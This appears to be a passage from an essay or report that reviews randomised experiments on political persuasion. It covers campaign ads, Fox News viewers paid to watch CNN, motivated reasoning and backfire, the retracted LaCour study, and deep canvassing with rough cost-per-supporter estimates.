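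Perry's standing with voters was 4.73 percentage points higher in the weeks the ads ran, according to a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials. (Kalla and Broockman report the same effect as 5.4 points.) A week later the difference was −0.17 points, or effectively zero. J-PAL puts the cost at less than $5 a vote, because five points is 700,000 of Texas's roughly 14 million voters and the heaviest schedule of ads cost about $3 million a week. That figure applies only if the election is in the same week as the ads.

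The experiment doesn't show why the effect vanished. On Zaller's account, the ads brought Perry's good points to mind, but other thoughts soon replaced them. Some persuasion lasts longer, however. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) found that op-eds moved readers by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and that the shift lasted at least a month. An op-ed makes an argument about a policy, which readers can repeat to themselves later. A short ad for a sitting governor may give viewers much less to remember, but nobody has compared the two directly.

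### One more advertisement

Perry's ads ran before most voters were following the race. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential election during the campaign. In each of 29 weeks between March and November, the polling company YouGov surveyed 1,000 or 2,000 Americans. The researchers randomly assigned each person to watch either that week's political ads (one or two, depending on the week) or a car insurance commercial. Everyone then rated the candidates and said how they would vote.

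Across 34,000 people and 59 comparisons, an ad moved opinion of its target by an average of 0.05 points on a five-point scale in the direction its makers wanted. It moved vote intention by 0.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.7, so the true effect could be zero.

A small average effect could hide ads that work very well on some people and backfire on others. Coppock and colleagues compared Democrats with Republicans, attack ads with positive ones, candidates' ads with those of outside groups, and battleground states with the rest. They found little difference in any of these comparisons, apart from a sign that Democrats responded more to ads for their own side. But they also estimated that the true effects on vote choice vary across experiments with a standard deviation of 2 points, nearly three times the average effect, although with samples of this size a statistical test could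 not tell that variation from chance.

The weekly results also show how selective publication can mislead readers. If journals had printed only the statistically significant weeks, readers would have seen one large success and a few ads that backfired, and would have looked for reasons in the content of those ads. The *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* gives the largest gain in favourability as 0.43, nearly nine times the average, though most of that gain was probably due to chance.

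### Whether repeated exposure adds up

Like the canvassing experiments, these studies measure the effect of one extra contact, and small effects might still add up over a campaign that airs hundreds of thousands of ads. One pollster compared the method to a medical trial in which "one group ate a single potato chip, the other had none."

Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, tried to test directly whether persuasive effects accumulate, using partisan news items rather than campaign ads. In November 2017 they gave 7,393 people one of three articles: one for legalising marijuana, branded MSNBC; one against it, branded Fox News; or one about grocery shopping. A week later they offered a second article, and a week after that they asked for opinions again. The first article still had some effect after a week, and two further experiments, on breaking up large technology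 companies, gave similar though partly weaker signs of persistence. These effects lasted longer than those of the Perry ads, perhaps because neither party's voters had settled views on these topics.

Baum and colleagues could not determine whether the effects of repeated exposure accumulate, and they doubt that any affordable experiment can. Suppose one article moves opinion by 2 points and a second adds 1 more. Detecting the 1-point difference takes four times as many people as detecting the 2-point one, and those people must have received the right combination of articles. Nearly 40 percent of the original sample had also dropped out by the third survey. The earlier work they review has mixed results. In one experiment, a second dose of friendly partisan news had a further but smaller effect, and in another, repetition had no effect.

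The alternative is to randomise a whole campaign. Acronym, a left-leaning organisation, did this in 2020 when it spent $8.9 million on social media ads against Donald Trump in five battleground states. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen et al., 2023) compared 1.7 million voters whom Acronym targeted with about 288,000 whom it randomly excluded from the ads. A statistical model had rated all of them as persuadable and not very attentive to politics. Over eight months the average targeted voter received 754 ad impressions, about 22 a week.

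According to official voting records, the ads had no detectable effect on average turnout, which was 0.06 points lower among the targets (interval −0.30 to 0.17). But the ads seem to have helped Biden slightly. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people the model scored as leaning towards Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those it scored as leaning towards Trump. The difference between the two groups is only just significant (p = 0.036), and Aggarwal and colleagues used the model's scores partly because party registration, which they had planned to use, was missing for most of the sample. Taken at face value, the two effects come to roughly 3,000 net votes among the leaners on both sides, or close to $3,000 a vote. The study also cannot show whether the ads changed whom people voted for, which was Acronym's aim, because turnout records only show who voted.

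In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) took ads away instead of adding them. They worked with Meta, which owns both platforms, to replace all political ads in the feeds of randomly chosen users with other ads for the six weeks before the 2020 election. The sample was 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. Facebook users in the control group saw an average of 72 different political ads over the period, for a total of 132 impressions. Removing the ads had no detectable effect on what people knew, how they rated Trump, or whether they voted or gave money.

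Allcott and colleagues estimated the effect on Trump's favourability precisely, ruling out anything larger than 0.024 standard deviations. Their estimate for votes is less precise. They scored a Trump vote as 1, a Biden vote as −1 and anything else as 0, and could rule out an effect above 0.027 on that scale. That is a change of 2.7 percentage points in the gap between the candidates, which is more than enough to decide a close state. They also give the largest plausible effect on turnout as "0.0069 percentage points", but this is almost certainly a proportion, meaning about 0.7 points, because a sample of this size could not give such a precise estimate.

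The data on who saw which ads may matter more than the null result. Campaigns showed Democratic ads mainly to Democrats and Republican ads mainly to Republicans, and undecided voters saw fewer political ads than decided voters. Of the presidential ads that Facebook users saw, 46 percent asked for donations and only 26 percent tried to persuade. Much of this advertising had no realistic chance of changing a vote because its buyers had other aims.

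Even so, the effects measured in surveys do not add up from one ad to the next. The average ad in the 2020 presidential race moved people by about 0.8 points in the tests that Hewitt and colleagues analysed. If just seven of the 72 ads an average user saw had each moved people that much, and the effects had added up, the total would have been nearly six points. Removing the ads would have revealed a change that large.

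### When both sides advertise

As with canvassing, competition between campaigns can't explain these results. The two groups in the 2016 experiments differed by only one ad. On Facebook, Democrats and Republicans mostly saw ads from their own party, and Allcott and colleagues found no effect in either group. An election result, by contrast, reflects only the difference between the two campaigns' effects.

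Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022) estimated that difference from real elections by looking at how votes changed where one side aired more television ads than the other. Their evidence is weaker than a randomised trial, since campaigns choose where to advertise. But few candidates would agree to go off the air as an experiment, as an article in The New Republic notes. As Hewitt and colleagues report the findings, the effect on each person is small but accumulates over a large volume of ads, and it comes from changing people's choice more than from getting supporters to the polls. On this evidence a campaign pays about $200 for each net vote. (A supporter won from the opponent counts as two net votes.)

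Suppose five million people vote in a state, and one party spends $24 million on television ads while the other spends $20 million. If every $200 adds one vote to a party's margin, the first party's ads add 120,000 votes, or 2.4 points, and the second party's add 100,000, or 2 points. The net effect is 20,000 votes, or 0.4 points, in the first party's favor. But if the first party had not advertised, its margin would have been 2.4 points lower.

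Four-tenths of a point can decide an election, as in Michigan in 2016, which Trump won by fewer than 11,000 votes out of 4.8 million. But the example assumes that the last million dollars buys as many votes as the first, which is doubtful. It also uses a price that Hewitt and colleagues chose for a typical competitive Senate race. Votes would probably cost more in a presidential race, where voters know the candidates better. Coppock and colleagues found that ads worked about as well in battleground states, where viewers had already seen many more of them, but their estimates are too imprecise to show whether returns diminish.

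Social media ads could be cheaper per vote than television ads. According to a research brief on the Facebook and Instagram study, published by the Cato Institute, $1,000 of social media ads gained at most 30 net votes, compared with about 6 for television. The true figure for social media could be zero.

### Better advertisements

If weak messages are the problem, some ads should do much better than others, and a campaign that finds the good ones should gain. Hewitt and colleagues examined this using data from Swayable, a company that tests ads for campaigns. Swayable gave them every experiment it had run on candidate videos in the 2018 and 2020 elections, so nobody could have left out the failures. The 146 experiments covered 617 ads from Democratic and other left-leaning groups and had more than 500,000 respondents. Several of the paper's authors have a financial interest in Swayable,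 but the academics analysed the raw data independently and were free to publish any result.

People watched one of the ads or a public service film on a subject such as texting while driving, then said how likely they were to vote for each candidate. The effects below are in points on a 0 to 100 scale of that likelihood. A simpler count of votes gave similar results. Hewitt and colleagues estimated how much the ads' true effects varied after removing the variation due to chance. The article's text gives the spread for 2018 as 1.5 points, which the *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* correct to 1.4. The last two columns are calculated from those estimates, assuming that true effects follow a bell curve and that a campaign can identify its best ad without error.

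| Races | Average ad | Spread of true effects (standard deviation) | Best of 10 ads | Best of 100 ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, below president | 2.3 | 1.4 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| 2020, below president | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 2020, president | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

Choosing ads well roughly doubles their effect, but even the best presidential ad out of a hundred moves viewers who have just watched it by less than two points. The effect is far smaller in the field. To match the cost of $200 a vote, Hewitt and colleagues had to assume that an ad has about a hundredth of the effect on air that it has in the survey.

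Doubling a small effect across millions of viewers is valuable, but picking the right ad in advance is hard. Research assistants coded each video for traits that scholars and consultants think make ads persuasive, including attack or praise, anger, new facts, testimonials and who delivers the message. Almost none of these traits consistently predicted an ad's success across elections. The only consistent result in 39 comparisons was that pushier ads did more for a candidate's rating in both sets of 2020 races, but this pattern did not hold for vote intention. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman and colleagues (2024) found that campaign professionals were barely better than chance at predicting which messages would be most persuasive in survey experiments, and not meaningfully better than ordinary members of the public.

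Campaigns therefore test their ads. The testing company Swayable worked in 6 of the 30 closest House races in 2018 and 20 of the 36 closest in 2022. In *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026*, it claims to have tested ads for the overwhelming majority of battleground congressional campaigns in 2025. Hewitt and colleagues simulated how many votes testing would gain, assuming that an ad costs $15,000 to make and $2.50 per viewer to test. They found that a campaign should spend 10 to 13 percent of its media budget on testing, and that testing favours campaigns with more money. A campaign with $5 million would gain about 15,000 votes on top of the 25,000 it would have won with an untested ad, while one with $1 million would gain about 1,600 on top of 5,000.

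Campaigns would need much larger tests than they usually ran to get the simulated gains. In the 2020 tests, about 700 people watched each presidential ad. A simple comparison of two groups that size has a standard error of 2.7 points on a yes-or-no question about the vote. Adjusting for party and past opinions reduces the error, but it stays far above the 0.3 points by which presidential ads really differ, so a ranking from one such test is mostly luck. A $5 million campaign that followed the simulation could spend $500,000 on ten ads and 14,000 test viewers for each.

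The simulation also assumes that the ad with the larger effect in a survey has the larger effect on election day. Hewitt and colleagues know of no test of this assumption, and an effect that is larger in the first five minutes might also fade faster. Some indirect evidence supports the assumption. Seven ads that Coppock and colleagues retested later in the 2016 campaign worked about as well as before, and several policy ads that did best in one test also tended to do best six months later.

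### Why the effects stay small

The ads in the survey experiments had small effects even though they reached people. In the 2016 study, between 91 and 96 percent of the people who watched a campaign ad remembered seeing one, and it still moved them by less than a point. Reach was a much bigger problem online, where campaigns spent most of their presidential budget on their own supporters and undecided voters saw the fewest ads. A Facebook campaign aimed at undecided voters might do better. Acronym's campaign came closest to that, and its effects on turnout were tiny, but nobody measured its effect on votes.

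The differences between races in the Swayable archive are the best evidence that the audience limited how much the ads could persuade. Swayable tested ads from the same side of politics in each race, and in 2020 the average ad's effect was about 50% larger for a Senate or House candidate than for Biden. Voters knew less about the Senate and House candidates, so Broockman and Kalla's account of familiarity would predict this difference. The 2018 effects were larger still, though part of that gap may be because Swayable let respondents choose "no opinion" that year.

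Every study tested short, one-way messages, so the limits in the table apply to that format and don't show how far a more skilful persuader could go. A language model could write more versions for less than $15,000 each, but on these estimates the best of a hundred presidential ads is only about twice as persuasive as the average one. To do much better than that, the model would have to do something an ad cannot, such as reply.

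## Fox News viewers paid to watch CNN: partisanship and prior beliefs

In 2020 Broockman and Kalla paid regular Fox News viewers, nearly all of them Republicans, to watch CNN for a month. This was much more exposure than any advertisement provides, but to an audience that seemed much harder to persuade. The viewers learned things that Fox had barely covered and became slightly more critical of Donald Trump, but they didn't change their party or, as far as the study could tell, their vote. In *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, Broockman and Kalla (2025) contrast this result with a common view in political psychology that loyal partisans reject whatever the other side's sources tell them.

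### Four weeks of the other channel

Broockman and Kalla described the design in an interview with Ayuko Picot, *Priority Theme Spotlight*. They used records from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox News and almost no CNN or MSNBC, and invited them by letter to take a paid survey. In a second survey, they asked people which of up to seven prime-time slots they would be willing to spend watching CNN for money. Only the 763 people who agreed entered the experiment. The researchers randomly chose 304 of them, by household, and paid them $15 an hour to watch CNN from 31 August to 25 September 2020. The other 459 got no such offer. Since everyone in both groups had been willing to switch, a difference between the groups should come from the viewing rather than from differences in who agreed to watch.

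According to Truth or Fiction, a fact-checking site that quotes the draft paper, the participants' average age was 54, 95 percent were white, 92 percent called themselves Republicans and 90 percent had voted in 2016. They said they watched Fox for an average of 14 hours a week.

To check that people watched, the researchers sent everyone five surveys at random times during the month. The paid group's surveys included quiz questions about the CNN programmes they had signed up for, and the researchers paid them only if they answered correctly. On average they got 12.4 of 15 questions right. Lempinen (2022), in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*, puts their viewing at 5.8 hours of CNN a week. That is about 23 hours over the four weeks, at a cost of roughly $350 a person.

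The two channels covered different events that month. According to the passages that Truth or Fiction quotes, CNN devoted 21,244 words to Trump's failures to protect Americans from COVID-19 and 10,251 to the severity of the disease, while Fox devoted 2,086 and 709. Fox concentrated on racial protests and on Democrats' supposed sympathy with violent protesters. CNN said much less than Fox about the agreements under which the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain normalised relations with Israel, which Trump could claim as a success. Broockman and Kalla call this partisan coverage filtering, in which a channel selects the facts that suit its side and its viewers hear less about the others.

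### What moved and what stayed put

The table shows how the paid group differed from the unpaid group. The figures come from Yale Alumni Magazine, the City University of New York site News Literacy Matters (2022), and *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French review of research on false news.

| Belief or attitude | Effect of a month of CNN |
|---|---|
| Biden's supporters would be happy to hear that police officers had been shot | −10 percentage points |
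| Support for voting by mail | +7 percentage points |
| Other countries controlled the pandemic better than the US | +6 percentage points |
| Biden would end police funding | −6 percentage points |
| People can suffer from long COVID | +5 percentage points |
| Rating of Trump, from 0 to 100 | −2.9 points |

The paid viewers' agreement that Fox would report it if Trump did something wrong also fell by 0.20 standard deviations. Their opinion of CNN did not improve, and Lempinen reports that their trust in Trump fell but their trust in Biden did not rise. They learned facts and revised their picture of what Democrats wanted, but their views on policing, climate change and race hardly changed, and neither did their party identification.

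Broockman and Kalla found no effect on the presidential vote, but their sample was too small to rule one out. If nine in ten of the unpaid group voted for Trump, a simple comparison of groups this size has a standard error of about two points, so the study could easily have missed a shift of three. Other evidence suggests that cable news moves votes, including the study of Fox's arrival in American towns. Martin and Yurukoglu (2014), in *Bias in Cable News*, estimate that 2.5 extra minutes of Fox a week raised the likelihood of voting Republican by 0.3 points among viewers who watched more because of the channel's position in the cable line-up. These viewers are probably less committed than people who choose to watch 14 hours a week.

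A few features of the design could have inflated the effects. The paid viewers knew a quiz was coming, so they probably watched more closely than people normally watch television. They also knew who was paying them and may have changed their answers to please the researchers, though one might then expect more favorable opinions of CNN too. The researchers didn't ask them to give up Fox, and some could have recorded it to watch later, but they usually watched less of it. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of more CNN from the effect of less Fox. The results also apply only to people willing to watch a rival channel for money.

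Even so, the effects are large by the low standards of American political persuasion. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment from the 2024 election, ranks them a little below the effects it found and well above those of online political advertising. A month of news has advantages over an advertisement because it gives people many more hours of material, much of it new to them.

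### When the payment stopped

Three days after the last paid week, the two groups still differed substantially. In late November 2020, 727 of the 763 participants answered a final survey. According to Lempinen, the viewers had almost completely returned to their old viewing habits and opinions. Kalla was more cautious, telling Yale Alumni Magazine that the later data were inconclusive, but that most viewers had returned to Fox and many of the effects appeared to have faded.

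The effects may have faded because viewers forgot what they had seen on CNN, or because they went back to watching Fox. Broockman and Kalla argue that a favourite channel "replenishes" its viewers' loyalties daily, so an effect that comes from hearing the other side should fade once people stop hearing it. The two months also included the election and Trump's claims that fraud had cost him the presidency, which bore directly on the beliefs about postal voting that CNN had shifted. To separate forgetting from renewed persuasion, researchers would need a group that stopped watching CNN and did not go back to Fox.

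### Why partisans might resist

The prediction that these viewers would resist CNN comes from the theory of motivated reasoning, which holds that people judge evidence partly by whether they like its conclusion. In the classic demonstration, a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty, all of them students, mixed evidence about whether it deters crime. Both groups said afterwards that they were more convinced of what they already believed.

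Charles Taber and Milton Lodge (2006) used arguments about gun control and affirmative action to identify three biases that make people resist persuasion. People rate arguments on their own side as stronger (the prior attitude effect), work hard to find faults in opposing arguments (disconfirmation bias), and choose to read the side they agree with when given the choice (confirmation bias). If the arguments people think of in reply are strong enough, an unwelcome message could leave them more opposed than before. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler (2010) reported an instance of this backfire effect. They gave people mock news articles, some of which corrected the false belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction just before the 2003 invasion. Conservatives who read the correction were more likely to hold the belief than those who did not. Decades earlier, Lazarsfeld and colleagues had noticed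 "several boomerangs" in Erie County among people who resented what they read or heard.

The main rival account is parallel updating. Coppock (2022), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, argues that nearly everyone moves at least a little in the direction of the evidence, and opposed groups move by about the same amount. Democrats and Republicans who read the same article would both shift towards its conclusion and remain about as far apart as they started. The claim rests on 23 randomised experiments, according to a profile of Coppock by EGAP, a network of researchers who run experiments on politics.

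Coppock also reinterprets the 1979 result. Lord and colleagues did not compare the students with a group that saw no evidence, and they asked them how their opinions had changed, which people are poor at judging. A student who says "I am more convinced now" may be restating a strong opinion.

### Two partisans and one study

Coppock gave Yale Alumni Magazine the example of free school lunches and dropout rates, and some invented numbers show how his account works. Suppose a supporter of free lunches thinks it 80 percent likely that they reduce dropout, and an opponent thinks it 20 percent likely. A new study finds fewer dropouts where lunches are free. Both people think such a finding is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, gives

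$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{finding if the claim is true})}{P(\text{finding if the claim is false})}$$

The supporter's odds double from 4:1 to 8:1, a probability of 89 percent. The opponent's odds double from 1:4 to 1:2, or 33 percent. Both have changed their odds by the same factor, and neither has reasoned badly. Yet the supporter still thinks the claim very likely and the opponent still thinks it probably false. They would need a lot more evidence to agree, and after five such studies they would be at 99 and 89 percent.

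In the same formula, ordinary distrust shrinks the effect without reversing it. If the opponent suspects that the researchers would have reported fewer dropouts anyway, he might put the ratio at 1.2 instead of 2 and move only from 20 to 23 percent. The report would backfire only if he put the ratio below 1, meaning that he took it as a sign that the claim is false, perhaps because he believes the source habitually lies. A ratio of 0.8 would take him down to 17 percent.

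But equal shifts do not prove that opponents give unwelcome evidence its full weight. In Broockman and Kalla's formula for candidate ratings, people whose opinion is further from a message should move further towards it, so opponents who only match supporters may be discounting the message a good deal. The finding that opposed groups shift by similar amounts is better supported than any explanation of it. In a note to a seminar at the University of Chicago, Coppock called the chapter on how people process information "probably the shakiest portion" of his manuscript.

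### The search for backfire

Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, looked for backfire where, in theory, it should be most likely. In June 2016, about ten days after a gunman killed 49 people at an Orlando nightclub, they ran an experiment on gun control with a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans. One group saw graphs, supposedly from an academic article, showing that gun control reduces deaths and assaults. A second group saw graphs showing the opposite, and a third saw none. The researchers had asked everyone beforehand whether they supported stricter gun laws, so they could examine supporters and opponents separately.

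The test compares group averages. If opponents of gun control who saw favourable evidence ended up more opposed than opponents who saw nothing, the evidence must have backfired for some of them. Guess and Coppock found no such reversal in either camp, nor in two further experiments, on the minimum wage and the death penalty, with online volunteers. The test can miss individual cases, because a group can move towards the evidence on average while a few of its members move away. If some people had moved towards the evidence and others away, the spread of opinions should have widened, but it did not.

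People who saw graphs with evidence against gun control scored 0.62 on the researchers' measure of belief, compared with 0.69 for those who saw no evidence, each with a standard error of 0.02. But average support for gun control policies barely differed between the three groups. As with the Fox viewers, factual beliefs changed more readily than political positions.

According to Guess and Coppock, Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter ran 36 versions of Nyhan and Reifler's design on different issues and found backfire in only one. Wood and Porter also tried to repeat the original findings and failed. Evidence of backfire has held up better for vaccines. Nyhan and colleagues found that correcting a vaccine myth made people who disliked vaccines less willing to get one, and a second study by Nyhan and Reifler found the same. Outside the laboratory, Russian television in Ukraine seems to have persuaded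 mainly viewers who already leaned towards Russia. Backfire can happen, but persuaders facing a hostile audience should mostly expect a small gain.

### When the party leader disagrees

Party loyalty might still block persuasion by making people follow their leaders whatever the arguments. Cues from one's own party do have an effect. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* tested messages about reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, a subject few people have fixed opinions about. Support was about 0.4 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10 when the message came from someone in the reader's own party rather than the other party, and the gap was nearly the same for Republicans and Democrats. Trust in the messenger differed by more than a point.

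Partisan cues can also polarise people when facts do not. *Endorsements vs. information* describes a series of experiments run with American health authorities during the pandemic. Endorsements by partisan figures often lowered people's intention to get vaccinated, and an endorsement by Trump polarised them. Expert guidance and nonpartisan information often raised people's intention to get vaccinated and rarely polarised them.

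In *Partisans' Receptivity to Persuasive Messaging Is Undiminished by Countervailing Party Leader Cues* (2023), Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand tested whether people are harder to persuade when their party's leader disagrees with an argument. They showed 4,531 Americans arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues, and told some of them that their own party's leader, Trump or Biden, took the opposite position. Learning the leader's position changed people's views, often by more than the arguments did, but the arguments worked about as well when people knew that their leader disagreed.

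The two effects add together. Suppose an argument raises support for a policy by 4 points and a leader's opposition lowers it by 6. Support then falls by 2 points among people who hear both, instead of the 6 it would fall without the argument. The leader's influence competes with the argument's, so a persuader can offset it with better arguments or a trusted figure who takes the other side. Participants in the experiment couldn't choose what they saw, though, whereas in ordinary life a leader's position also affects which arguments people come across.

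### Seeing, accepting and voting

Partisanship could limit persuasion at three stages, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. It clearly affects what people see. PoliSciData summarises another study of viewing records, in which Broockman and Kalla estimate that about one in seven Americans watches more than eight hours of partisan television a month, and that few of those whose party matches their channel also watch the other side's. The CNN experiment overcame this by paying Fox News viewers to switch, and most went back when the payments ended. Broockman told PolitiFact that partisan media have power partly because their viewers do not want alternatives.

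Partisanship affects what people choose to watch more than whether they accept what they see. Committed Republicans who disliked CNN, and had heard Trump attack it for years, still took in much of what it reported. *Persuading the Enemy*, an experiment that accounted for which channels people would have chosen, also found that people who prefer partisan media can be persuaded to a limited extent. AI systems have since shifted the views of people who initially disagreed. Discounting messages from the other side probably reduces these effects, but few people resist them completely.

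Partisanship has its strongest hold on how people vote. A 2.9-point fall in Trump's rating will change the votes only of people who are nearly indifferent between the candidates, and a sample of devoted Fox viewers contains very few of them. The same shift in opinion can change many more votes when the ballot doesn't set the two parties against each other, which fits the larger effects of canvassing in primaries and ballot measures.

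## Deep canvassing: long conversations at the door

The Fox viewers who watched CNN needed about 23 hours of television to change their views a little, and most of the change seems to have faded within two months. Deep canvassing aims for a lasting change in about ten minutes. The canvasser asks what a voter thinks about an issue, listens without judging, and trades personal stories with the voter instead of reciting a script. According to Scientific American, the Los Angeles LGBT Center developed the method after it failed to stop Proposition 8, the ballot measure that banned same-sex marriage in California.

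### The retracted study

The first published test, LaCour and Green's *When contact changes minds* (2014), described sending 22 gay and 19 straight canvassers to talk to 972 voters about same-sex marriage. Both groups seemed to change minds at first, but only the gay canvassers' effects seemed to last, for more than a year after one 20-minute conversation.

David Broockman and Joshua Kalla launched a pilot in May 2015 to extend the study. Michael LaCour had reported that over 12 percent of the voters he invited agreed to take his surveys, but Broockman and Kalla got a much lower rate. Hoping to copy his procedure, they contacted the survey firm they believed he had used. The firm said it had no knowledge of the project and had never employed the person they asked for (Broockman, Kalla and Aronow 2015, *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)*).

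LaCour claimed to have recruited two separate groups of Los Angeles voters, partly through referrals from friends and family. Yet both groups' initial ratings of gay people, on a scale from 0 to 100, were statistically indistinguishable from those in a 2012 national survey. In real surveys, many people answer 50, and people's answers change considerably from one survey to the next. In LaCour's later surveys, the cluster at 50 disappeared, and each person's rating differed only slightly and randomly from their first, with the differences following a perfect bell curve. Anyone could produce nearly the same dataset by sampling the national survey and adding random noise.

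Donald Green, LaCour's co-author, asked *Science* to retract the paper. The journal did so on 28 May, on the grounds that LaCour had misrepresented payments to participants and the study's funding, and had not produced the original survey data (McNutt, 2015, *Editorial retraction*). LaCour did not agree to the retraction. He said he had destroyed the data for confidentiality reasons, according to Retraction Watch's *10 years after the downfall of a same-sex marriage canvassing study*. *The Unraveling of Michael LaCour* (Bartlett, 2015) reports that he admitted claiming $793,000 in research grants that did not exist. After the retraction, the effect of deep canvassing remained untested.

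### The Miami experiment

Broockman and Kalla then tested the method in Miami-Dade County, Florida, which had recently banned discrimination against transgender people and where local activists feared a backlash. The researchers invited 68,378 registered voters to take a survey that did not mention canvassing, and 1,825 responded. They assigned half of the respondents to a conversation about transgender people and half to a placebo conversation about recycling. The 56 canvassers, 15 of them transgender, reached 501 respondents, or 27 percent. In the conversations about transgender people, canvassers asked voters to explain their views, showed a video with arguments on both sides, and asked voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different.

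The conversations raised ratings of transgender people by about 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with a rise of 8.5 points in Americans' ratings of gay men and lesbians between 1998 and 2012. The gain in acceptance was still there three months later. It appeared among both Democrats and Republicans, whether or not the canvasser was transgender. By contrast, the retracted study had reported lasting change only with gay canvassers.

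Surveys three days and three weeks after the visits found no difference between the groups in support for the anti-discrimination law. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people did not know the word "transgender", so they added a definition from the six-week survey onwards. Support was then 0.36 points higher in the canvassed group than in the other group, on a seven-point scale. They next showed everyone an attack ad from a campaign against a similar law elsewhere. Support fell in both groups, but the gap between them was still 0.40 points. By three months the ad's effect had gone and the gap was 0.30 points.

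This evidence on the law is weaker than the evidence on attitudes. The researchers changed the question after two null results, although they registered the change before collecting the new data. Each survey had about 400 respondents, and two of the three gaps were significant only on a one-sided test, which is easier to pass than a two-sided test.

### Stories and arguments

Kalla and Broockman followed up with three larger experiments in seven places, reported in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (2019). Their 230 canvassers spoke to 6,869 people, including those who got a placebo conversation. The effects in the table are in standard deviations and cover everyone who came to the door or phone, even if they ended the conversation early. An effect of 0.08 would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd.

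| Experiment | Share of targets reached | Average conversation | Effect | Last survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miami, transgender people | 27% | about 10 min | 0.16 | 3 months |
| Tennessee and California, immigrants: stories and arguments | 30% | 11 min | 0.08 | about 4.5 months |
| The same places: arguments only | 30% | 5 min | 0.02 (not significant) | about 4.5 months |
| Four cities, transgender people: personal stories and video | 22% | 10.5 min | 0.08 | 1 month |
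| The same cities: video story only | 22% | 7.7 min | 0.08 | 1 month |
| The same cities, by phone: personal stories | 19% | 6.6 min | 0.04 | 1 month |

The immigration experiment, in autumn 2018, shows most clearly that exchanging stories matters. In both versions of the conversation, canvassers asked for the voter's opinion, corrected common misconceptions and argued for more generous policies. In the full version, they also talked about immigrants they knew, or about themselves if they were immigrants, and asked about a time when someone had shown the voter compassion. The shorter version had no detectable effect. The full version raised the share of pro-immigrant policies that people strongly supported from 29 to 33 percent. The share they supported at all rose by 2.2 points, just short of statistical significance.

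The effect lasted through a midterm campaign in which Donald Trump repeatedly warned voters about a caravan of migrants approaching the border. In the two experiments on attitudes toward transgender people, the researchers showed all participants an opposing advertisement halfway through the follow-up surveys, and the effect was about the same on questions asked before and after it.

Kalla and Broockman attribute the failure of plain argument to people's reluctance to admit a mistake and their dislike of feeling manipulated. Arguments are also easier to rebut than a story about one person's experience. Someone told that immigrants are a small share of the population, for example, can reply that they still compete for jobs. But the full version lasted twice as long as the arguments-only version, so the extra time could explain some of the difference in effect. The video experiment makes that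 less likely, because its shorter conversations worked about as well as its longer ones, though the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a real difference.

In the video version, canvassers showed voters a transgender woman describing how a restaurant manager tried to make her use the men's restroom. Canvassers were not supposed to tell their own stories or ask for the voter's, and mostly didn't, so the voter's own story doesn't seem essential. Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, later tested three uses of stories separately and found support for "perspective-getting", or hearing about the experiences of someone in the other group.

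These experiments did not test listening separately, because every version with stories also had a canvasser who listened without judging. *Listen for a change?* (Santoro and colleagues, 2025) tested stories and listening separately. Trained professional canvassers held video conversations of about ten minutes with 1,485 Americans about unauthorised immigration. The researchers randomised whether the canvasser told a story about an undocumented immigrant and, independently, whether the canvasser practised high-quality listening. The story reduced prejudice and changed policy views, and the change was still there five weeks later. Good listening made people think better of the canvasser and think harder about the issue, but the story persuaded just as well without it.

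That result contradicts the usual account of why deep canvassing works, but it may not settle the question for conversations at the door. People who have signed up for a video conversation are likely to stay to the end, whereas about 30 percent of the voters whom canvassers reached with the full immigration script did not finish. Listening might help by keeping voters in the conversation long enough to get to the story, but nobody has tested this directly.

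### The price of changing one mind

The immigration experiment gives enough detail for a rough estimate of cost. Suppose a canvasser spends three minutes on each door, for walking, knocking and taking notes, and costs $30 an hour including supervision and travel. Both of these figures are assumptions. The rest come from the experiment:

$$\text{conversations per hour} = \frac{60c}{w + cm} = \frac{60 \times 0.30}{3 + 0.30 \times 11} \approx 2.9$$

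Here $c$ is the share of doors that lead to a conversation, $w$ is the minutes spent on each door and $m$ is the average length of a conversation. The canvasser knocks on nine or ten doors an hour, and each conversation costs about $10.50.

On the average policy, four more people in every hundred became strong supporters, so gaining one strong supporter takes 25 conversations, nearly nine paid hours and about $260. If any move into support counts, the gain is 2.2 people in a hundred, and each new supporter takes 45 conversations, 16 hours and about $480.

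The true cost is probably higher. The 30 percent is the share canvassers reached over the whole canvass, so if they called at some homes more than once, fewer than 30 percent of knocks led to a conversation. The organisations also spent about two months preparing. Getting sympathetic people to the polls costs much less. *Cost of Door-to-Door Canvassing is $19 Per Vote, Research Finds* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2004) reported Donald Green and Alan Gerber's estimate of $19 per extra vote for ordinary door-to-door canvassing.

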